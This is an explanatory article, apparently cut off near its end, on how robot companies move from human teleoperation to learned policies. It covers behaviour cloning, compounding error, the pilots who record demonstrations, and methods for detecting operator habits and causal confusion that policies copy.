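# Oversight of robots that move from human teleoperation to learned autonomy

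## How pilots control robots and how their recordings train a policy

In teleoperation, a person called the pilot or operator directly controls a robot's movements from a distance, whether from the next room or another country. Robotics companies use pilots to do work that a robot cannot yet do alone. They also record the pilots and use the recordings to train a policy, the learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and instructions into robot movements. The handoff is when the policy replaces the pilot as the robot's normal controller. After the handoff, people usually still watch, give advice and take back control when the policy fails, and companies often train the next version of the policy on what those people did. Anyone judging such a robot therefore needs to know whether a person or the policy was moving it at a given moment, and how well the policy works without help.

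Weave Robotics, a San Francisco startup, has been fairly open about the human help that its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, needs. Weave announced the robot in February 2026 at $7,999, or $450 a month. It has a fixed base and folds a pile of clean clothes on a tabletop in 30 to 90 minutes. It does most folds by itself, according to *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026), and Weave updates its AI model every week. When the robot cannot fold a garment or fix a mistake, a Weave employee controls it remotely for 5 to 10 seconds. Weave promises on its website, quoted in New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, that the employee sees only the head and wrist cameras and some diagnostic information, and that Weave collects no audio.

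The sources are less clear about which clothes need a person's help. New Atlas reports that the robot folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops autonomously but needs help with pants, undergarments and pillow cases. Jungco lists pants among the garments the system handles. Both may be right, since the system can handle pants with a person's help.

Weave also runs earlier commercial versions of the robot in laundromats, using policies from the startup Physical Intelligence. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said the laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). This figure is a share of total time, so it doesn't give the unaided success rate, which is the share of runs the policy completes without human help. On a load that takes an hour, the other 8% is almost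 five minutes of human control, enough for about 29 to 58 corrections of the advertised length, or fewer, longer ones. If those minutes were spread so that every load needed some help, the robot could be autonomous 92% of the time without finishing any load alone.

Isaac 0 and its mobile successor, Isaac 1, may still need a person to finish a job, according to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*. When Weave announced Isaac 1 in mid-2026, it said that Isaac 0 had folded customers' clothes for more than 2,000 hours.

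### From full teleoperation to unattended work

Companies tend to use "human in the loop" for at least four arrangements, which differ in what the person sends to the robot and in what controls its movement.

| Arrangement | What the person sends | What commands the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Continuous movement commands | The pilot |
| Takeover | Movement commands for a short spell | The pilot during the spell, the policy before and after |
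| Remote assistance | Advice or approval | The policy |
| Passive monitoring | Nothing, unless something goes wrong | The policy |

Weave has offered more than one of these. Its early plans, described on Y Combinator's *Weave Robotics* page, let customers ask the company to teleoperate the robot for a task it could not yet do. The 5-to-10-second correction on Isaac 0 is a takeover. Remote assistance is more familiar from driverless cars, where a person tells the car that it may go round an obstruction and the car steers itself. Passive monitoring is easy to overlook because it does not affect the robot's commands, but a robot that needs someone to watch it is not unattended.

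Development usually moves down the table. Pilots first do the whole task many times to produce training data. Then the policy starts each run, and pilots take over when it fails. As failures become rarer, pilots shift to advising and watching, and one person can cover several robots. Unattended work comes last, if at all. Progress can also reverse, since a new customer site or a bad model update can put the pilot back in charge for a while. The stages apply to individual tasks more than to whole robots. New Atlas reports that Isaac 0 folds a T-shirt alone but needs a person for a pillow case.

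Many humanoids are still near the top of the table. At the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said that most of the humanoids people see either have a pilot or follow very specific paths and chores, according to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*. The same month, a San Francisco cleaning service, Gatsby, used a humanoid controlled by a pilot in Mexico to clean an American home, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*.

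### The control rig and the recording

The equipment a pilot uses determines what goes into the training data. With leader arms, the pilot moves a set of arms with the same joints as the robot's. Sensors read each joint angle, and the robot's own arms follow. Mobile ALOHA, a research robot built at Stanford, worked this way. Researchers strapped themselves into a rig directly behind the robot's arms and puppeteered it through the task (Stanford, 2024). About 50 runs in a fixed setting were enough to train it on one task. OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay. Scientists want it to start folding* (2025) reported much the same number for a robot whose pilot used a joystick for each arm. That robot ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a large policy pretrained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

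With a virtual-reality rig, the pilot instead wears a headset that shows the robot's camera feeds and holds a controller in each hand. Software then computes joint angles that would put the robot's hands where the pilot's hands are. Hand tracking uses cameras or gloves to estimate the position of each finger as well. A robot's fingers differ from human ones in length, range of motion and often number, so the software can only match them approximately. This is one reason so much data comes from simple two-jaw grippers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* that such grippers make demonstrations easier to collect, while the many joints of a dexterous hand require better demonstrations.

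A demonstration is one recorded run of the task. Claru's *Training Data for GR00T N1*, a page from a company that sells such data, gives a typical specification: colour images from several cameras, the full state of the joints recorded at least 50 times a second, a written description of the task, camera calibration, and a label for whether the run succeeded. Training also needs the action, which is the command the robot is following at each time step. A one-minute demonstration at 50 steps a second holds 3,000 observation-action pairs.

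On leader-arm rigs, the recorded action is often the leader arm's position, not the robot's. When the robot's gripper closes on a mug, it stops, but the pilot's hand keeps squeezing. The gap between the two positions may be the log's only record of how hard the pilot meant to grip.

The log also lacks much of what a pilot knows and intends. The Mobile ALOHA pilot stands behind the robot and can look around the room, but the policy has only the camera images. If the pilot acts on something outside those images, the policy gets an example of a decision without the evidence for it, which researchers call an imitation gap. Weave's remote employees work from head and wrist camera feeds, so there is less room for such a gap. When a pilot pushes a mug aside to reach the coffee pot, the log records the push but not the reason, and the written label may be only "pour coffee".

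Fernando Flores, a pilot at the San Francisco data company Encord, uses robot arms to pour coffee and deletes the recording if they spill it, the Miami Herald reported. After a good pour, he empties the mug back into the pot by hand, so the recordings don't show the robot resetting the scene either.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning means training the policy to predict the pilot's recorded action from what the robot observed. Let oₜ be the observation at time step t (images, joint readings, instruction), aₜ the pilot's action, and f(oₜ; θ) the policy's output, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the neural network. Over N recorded steps, the simplest loss is

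L(θ) = (1/N) Σₜ ‖ f(oₜ; θ) − aₜ ‖²

The training program computes this loss on a batch of recorded steps, calculates a small change to θ that would lower it, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The formula has no term for the task or for whether the robot succeeds at it. It gives the policy as much credit for copying a pointless pause as for copying the grasp that matters, and it penalizes a one-centimetre error equally in open air and next to a wine glass.

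Squared error can also work badly when pilots do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the pilots reach around the left side of a mug and half around the right. The prediction with the lowest average error is the mean of the two, which runs straight into the mug. Many current policies therefore learn a probability distribution over actions. Their loss is −log p(aₜ | oₜ; θ), or an approximation to it, which is low when the policy gives high probability to what the pilot did. Diffusion models, a common way of doing this, start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into one plausible action, so the robot goes left or right instead of into the mug.

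Most of these policies also predict a short sequence of actions (a "chunk") rather than only the next one, partly because each prediction takes time. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 Turbo, a light version of its newest robot policy, needs about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the onboard computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. At 50 commands a second, six time steps pass during one prediction, so each prediction has to cover at least six steps.

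Pauses in the recordings are another reason to predict actions in chunks. If pilots tend to stop for half a second before a grasp, the usual next action for a motionless robot is to stay motionless, and a policy that predicts one step at a time can get stuck there. A chunk that covers a full second includes the end of the pause. However, the robot reacts late to changes that happen while it is executing a chunk, so engineers often compromise by executing only the first part and then predicting again.

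### Why small errors add up

A deeper problem with the loss is that it averages only over situations that pilots got into. Once the policy is in control, its own movements determine what the cameras show next. If the gripper lands a centimetre off, the sleeve may lie at an angle that no pilot recorded, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the one after that more likely still.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that, averaged over the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

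J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

With ε = 0.001, meaning the policy is right 99.9% of the time, and T = 400, the extra cost can reach 160 out of a maximum of 400. The T² factor comes from a worst case in which all the error falls on the first move. An average error rate of 0.001 over 400 steps allows a 40% chance of a wrong first move if there are no errors after a right one. If the robot cannot recover from a wrong first move, it loses all 400 steps, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 400 = 160 steps. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the run and the robot still cannot recover, the expected loss is about 70 steps.

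The result is much better if an expert who can recover also labels the states that the policy gets into, which is the idea behind the DAgger algorithm. The training data then include examples of how to recover, so a mistake no longer affects the rest of the run, and the extra loss grows on the order of εT. If each mistake loses about one step, the total is 0.4 steps in the same example, compared with 160.

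The first bound describes the worst case and is not a forecast. At 50 steps a second, 400 steps take eight seconds. Past 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, εT² is larger than T itself, so the bound can't rule out even complete failure. Isaac 0 works for half an hour or more per load, so folding must be far more forgiving than the worst case. A shirt that slips out of the gripper is still on the table, and the robot can try again. Weave's statistic for missed grasps counts only sequences of two or more in a row, presumably because a single miss matters little. Chunks also help, because with 50 actions per chunk, 400 steps contain only eight decisions, though each is harder to get right.

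Similarly, a takeover ends the chain of errors by returning the garment to an arrangement that resembles the training data, which takes the Weave employee five or ten seconds. The same argument counts against deleting every failed attempt, because a dataset of only clean pours has few examples of what to do once the mug has moved.

### What the strongest policies of late 2026 learn from

Language models learned from the internet. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language models' training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movement, and pilots can only produce it in real time. Developers have therefore added data from other sources, and the mix has changed quickly.

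The GR00T series, NVIDIA's open policies for humanoids and robot arms, has the clearest figures on training data. Version N1.6 learned from a few thousand hours of teleoperation. NVIDIA pretrained N1.7 on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work, recorded with head cameras, wrist cameras and hand tracking. It also reports that N1.7 used about 32,000 hours of human video and real demonstrations in total, plus about 8,000 hours of simulated runs. If the two counts are compatible, about 11,000 of the 32,000 hours were real demonstrations. GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in Austin on 9 November 2026, used about 403,000 hours of human video, according to 易. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in July, Xiaomi (2026) instead relied mainly on handheld grippers fitted with cameras, which people use to do the task directly, with no robot present.

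| Policy | Human video | Handheld gripper | Robot recordings | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 20,854 h | – | about 11,000 h (inferred) | about 8,000 h |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | – | 100,000 h | over 7,200 h, collected in homes | – |
| GR00T 2 | 403,000 h | 10,000 h | 23,500 h, teleoperation | – |

Teleoperation thus makes up about 5% of the hours of training data for GR00T 2. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the company's own robot recordings make up about 7% of the sum of the two figures in the table, although the final training stage also used public robot data and some additional gripper data. The absolute amount of teleoperation data is still rising, with NVIDIA's growing from a few thousand hours for N1.6 to 23,500 for GR00T 2. Pilots have more work than before, even though they supply a shrinking share of a much larger total.

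Human video is plentiful but contains no motor commands, and simulated physics never quite matches real physics, as NVIDIA explained when it introduced the first GR00T model in 2025. Recordings from real robots avoid both problems but are slow and expensive to make. Simulation is much faster. NVIDIA generated 750,000 synthetic runs in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

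GR00T 2, which NVIDIA calls a world action model, predicts both the robot's next actions and the next camera images, while a vision-language-action model predicts only actions. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, GR00T 2 predicts how the arm will move and what the part will do on contact. A video of a person doing the same job contains no robot motor commands, but it can still train the model to predict images. In NVIDIA's controlled comparison, adding more human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

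Results on new tasks suggest that pilots remain important. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. With no demonstrations, the average success rate was 40%. One demonstration per task, followed by a short round of further training, raised it to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations together took less than three minutes of robot time. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement, describes the zero-demonstration result as 40 of 50 tasks completed at least once, which sounds better than a 40% average but is compatible with it. A single demonstration per task added about 31 percentage points, compared with 20 from a very large quantity of video in the 72-task test, but the comparison is loose because the two tests used different measures.

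Data from the workplace also seems to improve a policy more than its volume would suggest. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence (2026) published Weave's account of its laundromat robots, which compared two versions of the policy π0.6. Both were trained for the specific job, but only one had Weave's data in its pretraining, the broad first stage of training. That version needed 50% fewer interventions per load, and runs of missed grasps fell by 42%. In the same post, Ultra, a company whose robots pack warehouse orders, reported that a robot had packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team handling the rest. The team's interventions also produce training data for the next model.

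Robots can now learn some tasks without being teleoperated through them. GR00T 2 learned to place and wet filter paper in a laboratory funnel from human demonstrations alone, and succeeded 65% of the time. A robot arm assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after demonstrations with a handheld gripper. The target robot still needed general movement data of its own, as 易 points out. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a new robot folded laundry without any laundry data from that robot. The model combines a four-billion-parameter language model from Google with a smaller network that generates the motions, but the company credits the training recipe more than this design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

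It is less certain that robotics will improve with scale as steadily as language models did. Song and colleagues wrote that robot learning had not yet shown a reliable scaling law, largely because physical data cost so much. Xiaomi has since reported that its model's prediction error on held-out recordings falls steadily as data and model size grow. This is evidence of scaling, but prediction error is what behaviour cloning minimises, and Ross and Bagnell's bound describes the gap between that error and success at the task.

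General-purpose AI models have also started to control robots. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on the same day as GR00T 2, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120, ahead of several specialised robot policies. But it took 18.56 seconds per action on average, roughly 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo. For now, the practical arrangement is for a general model to plan and check the work while a specialised policy moves the arms. When NVIDIA set GR00T 2 up this way on three toy-assembly jobs, the combination succeeded in 97 or 98 of every 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for the policy alone. The planner detects a dropped part and starts the recovery, which is often the remote employee's job on Isaac 0.

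### The people who make the recordings

Flores, the Encord pilot, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour coffee. He guides the arms to the pot, pours, puts the pot back, checks for spills, empties the mug and starts again, hundreds of times. He told the Miami Herald that the repetition can cause some discomfort. Once the basic movement works, he makes the task harder by moving the mug or changing the objects on the counter, because a policy trained in only one kitchen may fail in another. His colleagues open and close refrigerator doors, sort cutlery or plug cables into a copy of a data-centre rack. Encord has built a furnished home for them to work in.

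"Typically, we don't want any mistakes," Flores said, and he described more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds as bad data. Taken literally, this rule allows recordings of a fumble followed by a quick recovery, which are the kind of data a policy needs if the argument about compounding error is right. Encord's head of robot learning, Vineeth Velmurugan, says he wants robots that learn to correct their own mistakes. Outsiders can't easily tell how often recoveries remain in the data after pilots make their own deletions, so a buyer would benefit from asking.

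Encord, whose clients include Weave, charges up to $1,000 per hour of data. Some of the data Weave buys may therefore come from pilots who have never worked with its customers' laundry. At that top price, the 23,500 hours of teleoperation behind GR00T 2 would cost $23.5 million, and 403,000 hours would cost $403 million. That expense probably helps explain why NVIDIA turned to video for most of its data.

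Much of this work happens where wages are lower or where the state pays for it. Tutor Intelligence runs a 100-robot facility in Massachusetts, but only ten of its remote pilots are in Boston, and the rest are in Mexico and the Philippines. China has more than 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data. Not all of the work involves controlling a robot. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) describes a 28-year-old in an industrial town in southern India whose job is to stand at a desk and fold things so that robots can learn from it.

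A contributor to The Robot Report argues that a robot that needs fresh human demonstrations for everything new is "essentially just a labor system", and that humans might as well do the task themselves. The usual reply is that teleoperation is a temporary step toward better training methods. GR00T 2's results give this reply some support, since three minutes of recording per task is little work for a job that a robot will then do for years. They are weaker evidence that robots will need little human help after training, because a 95% success rate still leaves somebody to deal with one failure in every 20 attempts.

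Data companies seem to expect that robots at work will still need people to take control now and then. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen gave this as the reason when he said in mid-2026 that the company would open a teleoperation centre in Hayward, California, within three months. Hundreds of pilots there would learn where the policies fail. He said the work can move somewhere cheaper once those patterns are clear.

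## Finding which operator habits the policy has copied

A policy that learns a task from human operators can also copy their habits, such as hesitating or favouring a particular grip. Many of these habits do no harm, but some leave the robot stuck, and others make it fail as soon as conditions change. To fix a harmful behaviour, an engineer has to find out whether the policy copied it from an operator and, if so, which recordings to change.

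### How habits get into the data

Pilots often pause before a grasp or another difficult movement. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) found that policies trained on unfiltered recordings stop in the same places, where they can get stuck. The researchers wrote software that detects when the joints have barely moved for a set time, nudges the arms part of the way back towards their starting position and lets the policy try again. This raised success without retraining, by 5 to 10 percentage points across nine simulated two-armed tasks and by 15 to 35 points on a real task, fitting a connector into a socket.

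A robot that freezes before a grasp hasn't necessarily copied the habit from an operator. The connector policy idled even though it learned from a million simulated runs with no human pilot. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to the move from simulation to the real world.

Speed is an easier habit to trace. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced pilots placing a square nut on a rod in simulation. The inexperienced pilots took 1.74 times as long from grasp to success, and policies trained on their recordings took 1.95 times as long as policies trained on the experienced pilots' recordings. With 100 recordings each and a 25-second limit, the slower policies succeeded 35% of the time and the faster ones 55%. With a 100-second limit, they succeeded 52% and 57% of the time, so most of the gap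 was due to slowness. In a second task, moving a can between bins, most of the gap remained at the longer limit.

Communication delays and poor views add unnecessary movements to the training data. *Deep Imitation Learning for Humanoid Loco-manipulation through Human Teleoperation* (2023) warns that delays can make the commanded path jerky enough to damage a real robot. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) report that pilots overshoot and correct, miss grasps and stall when they cannot judge depth or their camera is out of line with the robot. A pilot may also move the robot's hand aside just to see behind it. A policy that copied these movements would keep making them even on a robot with no network delay and a clear view.

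A policy can turn an operator's preference for one method into a fixed habit. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on recordings of a robot tucking a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the recordings the robot slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. The trained policy always slid it. When the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, the policy failed every time, although a third of its training data showed a method that still worked. A policy that had copied a pilot's favoured grasp could fail in the same way if the next batch of objects had a different shape.

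Some rigs let operators start a built-in motion by pressing a button or speaking a command. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, 2025) calls these motions Teleoperation Augmentation Primitives. They can hold the gripper at a fixed angle, return the arm to a saved viewpoint, store a position for later, or unscrew a cap by turning, letting go and turning again. The log stores each press beside the movement commands as an extra number, which is +1 for a short window and −1 otherwise. The policy learns to predict this number too, and when its prediction rises above zero, the built-in motion takes over until it finishes.

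Copying these presses mostly helps. On the nut-and-rod task, success rose from 37% to 53%. On a real robot, the policy trained with the button signal unscrewed a cap in 14 of 21 attempts, compared with 8 of 21 for a policy trained on the same recordings without it. The policy without the signal tended to turn the cap once or twice and then lift, because a closed cap and a cap turned once look almost identical.

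The policy can also press at the wrong moment. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a drawer, it started the carrying motion with an empty gripper in 106 of 1,500 runs. All 106 failed because the motion used up more than half the time allowed. If the +1 label starts exactly at the press, the policy can learn to press in response to whatever usually comes just before, such as the gripper closing, even when the gripper is empty. Leaving the presses out of the training data can be worse than not using the built-in motions at all. On the nut task, a policy trained on the same motions without the presses succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 37% for a policy trained on ordinary recordings.

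A human-looking gesture is weak evidence that the policy has copied an operator's habit, because a person may have been controlling the robot at the time. This may be what happened when a Tesla Optimus robot seemed to take off an invisible headset.

### The imitation gap

Some habits make sense only with information that the pilot had and the policy lacks. Let o be what the policy observes and h what only the pilot can see. The pilot chooses an action using both. The policy has only o, so the best it can do is to average over the possible values of h:

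p(a | o) = Σₕ p(h | o) · p(a | o, h)

Suppose a pilot leans over to check which side of a mug the handle is on, then reaches for that side. If the handle is hidden from the policy's cameras and is on each side half the time, a policy that copies the pilot's reaches perfectly will reach for the wrong side in half of all runs. More recordings only make the 50% estimate more exact. A diffusion model doesn't help either, because it can choose between two routes when both are good, but here only one is right on each run.

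The view on the pilot's screen can also change the data in less obvious ways. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues tested this in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (October 2026), using PointHand, an interface that replaces the picture of a robot hand with a few dots at its joints and fingertips. Eighteen novices and four experts each made 100 attempts to put a simulated mug in a box, 2,200 in total, with about 19 seconds per attempt. The novices were split into three groups of six. One group saw the real shape of the hand, another saw 11 dots, all emphasized, and the third saw dots with only the five on the thumb and index finger emphasized. The experts saw the real hand.

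The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful recordings sampled from each group, so that groups with more successful recordings had no advantage. Each policy had two versions. One received a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera plus the robot's joint and wrist readings. The other received the positions of the 11 hand dots and two points on the mug. The table gives each policy's success within 20 seconds, with some figures calculated from the differences that Yamaguchi and colleagues report.

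| What the pilots saw | Successful recordings | Policy with point cloud | Policy with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand (novices) | 320 of 600 | 47.6% | 56.3% |
| All dots emphasized (novices) | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Thumb and index emphasized (novices) | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Real hand (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The novices with the thumb and index finger emphasized produced the most successful recordings and reported the least mental effort. The policy trained on their recordings was the weakest of the three novice policies when it used the point cloud, but the strongest, by only one point, when it used the dots. A data company that ranked these pilots by task completion rate would have put this group first, which would have been the wrong choice for a buyer whose policy uses a depth camera.

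Yamaguchi and colleagues relate the result to the imitation gap. Pilots act on the cues they see, and if the policy's input lacks those cues, consistent behaviour can appear inconsistent in the training data. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The group that saw all the dots emphasized was seeing the same dots the policy used, yet its recordings gained nothing from the switch, while recordings from the real-hand group, which never saw the dots, gained almost nine points. Matching the pilot's view to the policy's input is evidently not enough, and the two policies also differ in their network design.

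The study is also small. Each group had only six novices, which is few given that individual success rates in the real-hand group had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and the researchers did not test the differences between groups for significance. They varied the view only in simulation and gave the dot-based policy an idealized mug detector. When they ran the point-cloud policies on a physical robot for ten trials each, the policy trained on thumb-and-index recordings did best, with seven successes. Ten trials are too few to establish a ranking, but they give no reason to trust the simulated ranking on real hardware.

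### Causal confusion

In causal confusion, the policy has the evidence it needs but relies on some other signal that happened to accompany the right action in the data. This differs from an imitation gap, where the policy lacks that evidence. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described causal confusion in 2019. A standard example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the policy's input includes the light, the policy may learn to brake when the light is on. That rule predicts the recorded actions very well but is useless once the policy has to decide when to brake.

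A robot's own recent movement can mislead a policy in much the same way. Arm commands change very little from one fiftieth of a second to the next. If the policy can see its last action, or work it out from a few past frames, repeating that action gives a low loss at almost every step. In a one-minute recording with 3,000 steps and ten changes of direction, a policy that only repeated itself would be nearly right on about 2,990 steps and wrong on the ten where the direction changes, which are the ones that matter. Researchers call this the copycat problem. The version in driving is called the inertia problem. A stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so a policy can learn to keep a stopped car stopped, even after the light turns green.

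In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in robot arms, which they call motor inertia. They took π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, trained it further on 500 pick-and-place recordings, and then made its gripper close on nothing. The robot lifted its empty gripper in 82% of trials, compared with 94% when it held an object. In successful recordings a lift always follows a closed gripper, so once the gripper has closed, seeing whether it holds an object doesn't help the policy predict whether to lift or reopen. Deleting failed attempts, as Encord's pilots do with spilled coffee, removes some of the few recordings that could break this pattern.

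Even a sensible cue can stop working at the handoff. Pilots steer towards the object, so in their recordings the position of the arm gives away roughly where the object is. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, showed that policies trained on noisy object positions make use of this. They give the position reading a weight of

α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the typical size of the noise and √V is the typical error of the guess from the arm's position. On the nut-and-rod task, a diffusion policy behaved as if √V were about 6.5 mm. With 12 mm of noise, that makes α about 0.23, so the policy responded to a change in the reading less than a quarter as strongly as a policy trained without noise. That looks like useful protection against a bad sensor. But once the policy drives the arm, the arm's position reflects the policy's own earlier guesses. All 15 policies that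 qualified for the test followed a constant 10 mm error more closely than α predicted, and eight followed it fully. These experiments were in simulation with artificial noise, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for policies that work from camera images.

The bookshelf experiment in *CUPID* shows causal confusion on a real robot and a way to repair it. The robot had to pull out a target book, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. Agia and colleagues recorded equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls were against a white background. When they tested the policy only against white, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in 11 of 25 runs (44%). After they removed the recordings that their method identified as harmful, mainly horizontal pulls against white, a retrained policy succeeded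 in 21 of 25 runs (84%), a larger rise than chance would easily explain.

The researchers built the link with background colour into the data on purpose. At a data company, a similar link could arise by accident, for example if a pilot who prefers horizontal pulls always works at the white table.

### Checking a policy for copied habits

Comparing operators is a sensible first step because it can use existing recordings and test runs. An engineer measures each operator's pauses, time from grasp to finish, and share of runs with each type of grasp, then looks for matching values in the policy's runs. The log has to identify the operator behind each recording.

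Guo and colleagues used a version that required much more training, with nearly 1,000 policies in their main experiment. They measured how many recordings from the inexperienced pilots were as useful as one from the experienced pair. On the nut task, it took 1.55 recordings with a 25-second limit and 1.11 with a 100-second limit. A comparison with a single time limit can therefore make slowness look like incompetence. Slowness still costs money, because each of the inexperienced pilots' recordings took 1.93 times as long to make. Under the 25-second limit, the inexperienced pilots were cheaper only if their hourly pay was less than about a third of the experienced pilots'.

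Comparing operators cannot reveal a habit they all share. In PointHand, the middle, ring and little fingers moved 34% to 43% more per step than the thumb and index finger in every group, including the experts, although the designers expected those two to do most of the grasping.

To test whether a habit comes from a particular operator, the engineer can retrain the policy without that operator's recordings and see whether the habit disappears. This requires a full training run and a new set of robot tests for every operator. It also requires a control run with the same number of recordings removed at random, because a smaller dataset changes the policy too.

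Removing a pilot's recordings also changes the mix of styles, and Guo and colleagues found that the mix itself affects success. With 40 recordings, policies trained on one experienced pilot did better than a policy trained on both experienced pilots, by a margin equivalent to a rise from 30% to 44%. With 100 recordings and 100 seconds, a half-and-half mix of experienced and inexperienced pilots succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for inexperienced pilots alone. So if removing a pilot's recordings improves success, that pilot may have had a bad habit or may only have worked differently from everyone else.

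Causal confusion needs a different test, in which the engineer removes or disturbs an input. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, trained a policy on a simulated pick-and-place task until it succeeded 99.7% of the time. Success fell to 14.0% when they added objects and containers that resembled the right ones. They measured each stage separately and found that the robot could still do the movements but applied them to the wrong things. With three extra objects of the same colour as the target, it picked the right one only 39% of the time, but after a correct pick it still lifted and placed normally. With two extra containers of the right shape, it picked correctly but usually put the object in the wrong place. The recordings came from a script, so the reliance on colour and shape was not a human habit, but the test works the same way for human habits.

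Removing an input altogether can mislead. When Liu and colleagues took away the wrist camera, their robot reached for a distracting object in 12% of trials instead of 68%, which looks like an improvement. It also found the object it had been told to pick up in only 48% of trials, down from 88%. They therefore score a policy with pairs of edits. Some edits should leave the action alone, such as adding an object off to one side, and others should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. If R is how much the policy reacts to the first kind and S is the share of the required change it makes for the second, the score is

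GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the input has R = 0 and S = 0, so it scores zero. The test needs no robot runs once the edited examples exist. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with performance on trials designed to expose shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

These tests cover only cues that somebody thought to edit. Tests on recorded data can also be too reassuring, as Malili's policies show, because the recorded arm positions still come from a pilot who knew where the object was.

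If nobody has a suspect, the engineer can work backwards and trace failures to demonstrations. The method in *CUPID* starts by running the policy, 25 times on the real robot or 100 times in simulation, and marking each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates how much each recording raised or lowered the probability of the actions the policy took. Leaving out scaling factors, the score of recording d over m runs is

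score(d) = (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ · I(d, i)

where Rᵢ is the result of run i and I(d, i) is the estimated effect of recording d on the actions in that run. Recordings that made failed actions more likely get low scores. The engineer removes the lowest and retrains.

The scoring takes about as much computing as training the policy, which is a serious drawback for a large model. Agia and colleagues found that data chosen with a small policy for one task could improve π0, a larger model. The method doesn't show what is wrong with a low-scoring recording or how many to remove, and it ignores interactions between recordings. It can find only habits that affected success in the test runs. If the bin had kept its original weight distribution, sliding might have worked well, and the recordings of it would have scored well too.

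The remaining check comes before training, when software can score episodes as they are collected and give the pilot feedback before the next attempt. Narayanan and colleagues did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their system measures stalls, jerky motion, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the limits of the robot's range, and it uses a vision-language model to track the task's progress on camera. In 100 recordings, it caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It also flagged successful runs with poor motion, including a handover in which both arms were stretched almost to their limits.

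Feedback took 43 seconds after each run, or 20 if the analysis started during the run. A human expert needed 15 seconds, so the advantage is that no expert is required. The user study had three novices. On a handover task, the one who got feedback succeeded in 87% of trials, and the other two in 67% and 53%. The researchers did not train a policy on the results, so it is unknown whether the better scores led to a better robot.

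General quality scores and stall detectors may not always identify the operator habits that make a policy fail. In the bin and bookshelf experiments, scores based on a recording's general quality were higher for the smoother, more uniform movements, which caused the failures. A stall detector also cannot distinguish nervous hesitation from careful aim. Chen and colleagues found that filtering out pauses needs careful tuning and can make a policy less precise.

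### Whether more data or reinforcement learning removes habits

One objection to this work is that habits are a problem of small datasets. With enough pilots, individual quirks should average out, and reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own attempts, should remove the rest.

There is some evidence that more data helps. When Malili increased the number of recordings from 50 to 200, one type of policy relied less on the arm's position, and the weight it gave the object reading rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Recording a wider range of pilots should also help with a habit that only one pilot has.

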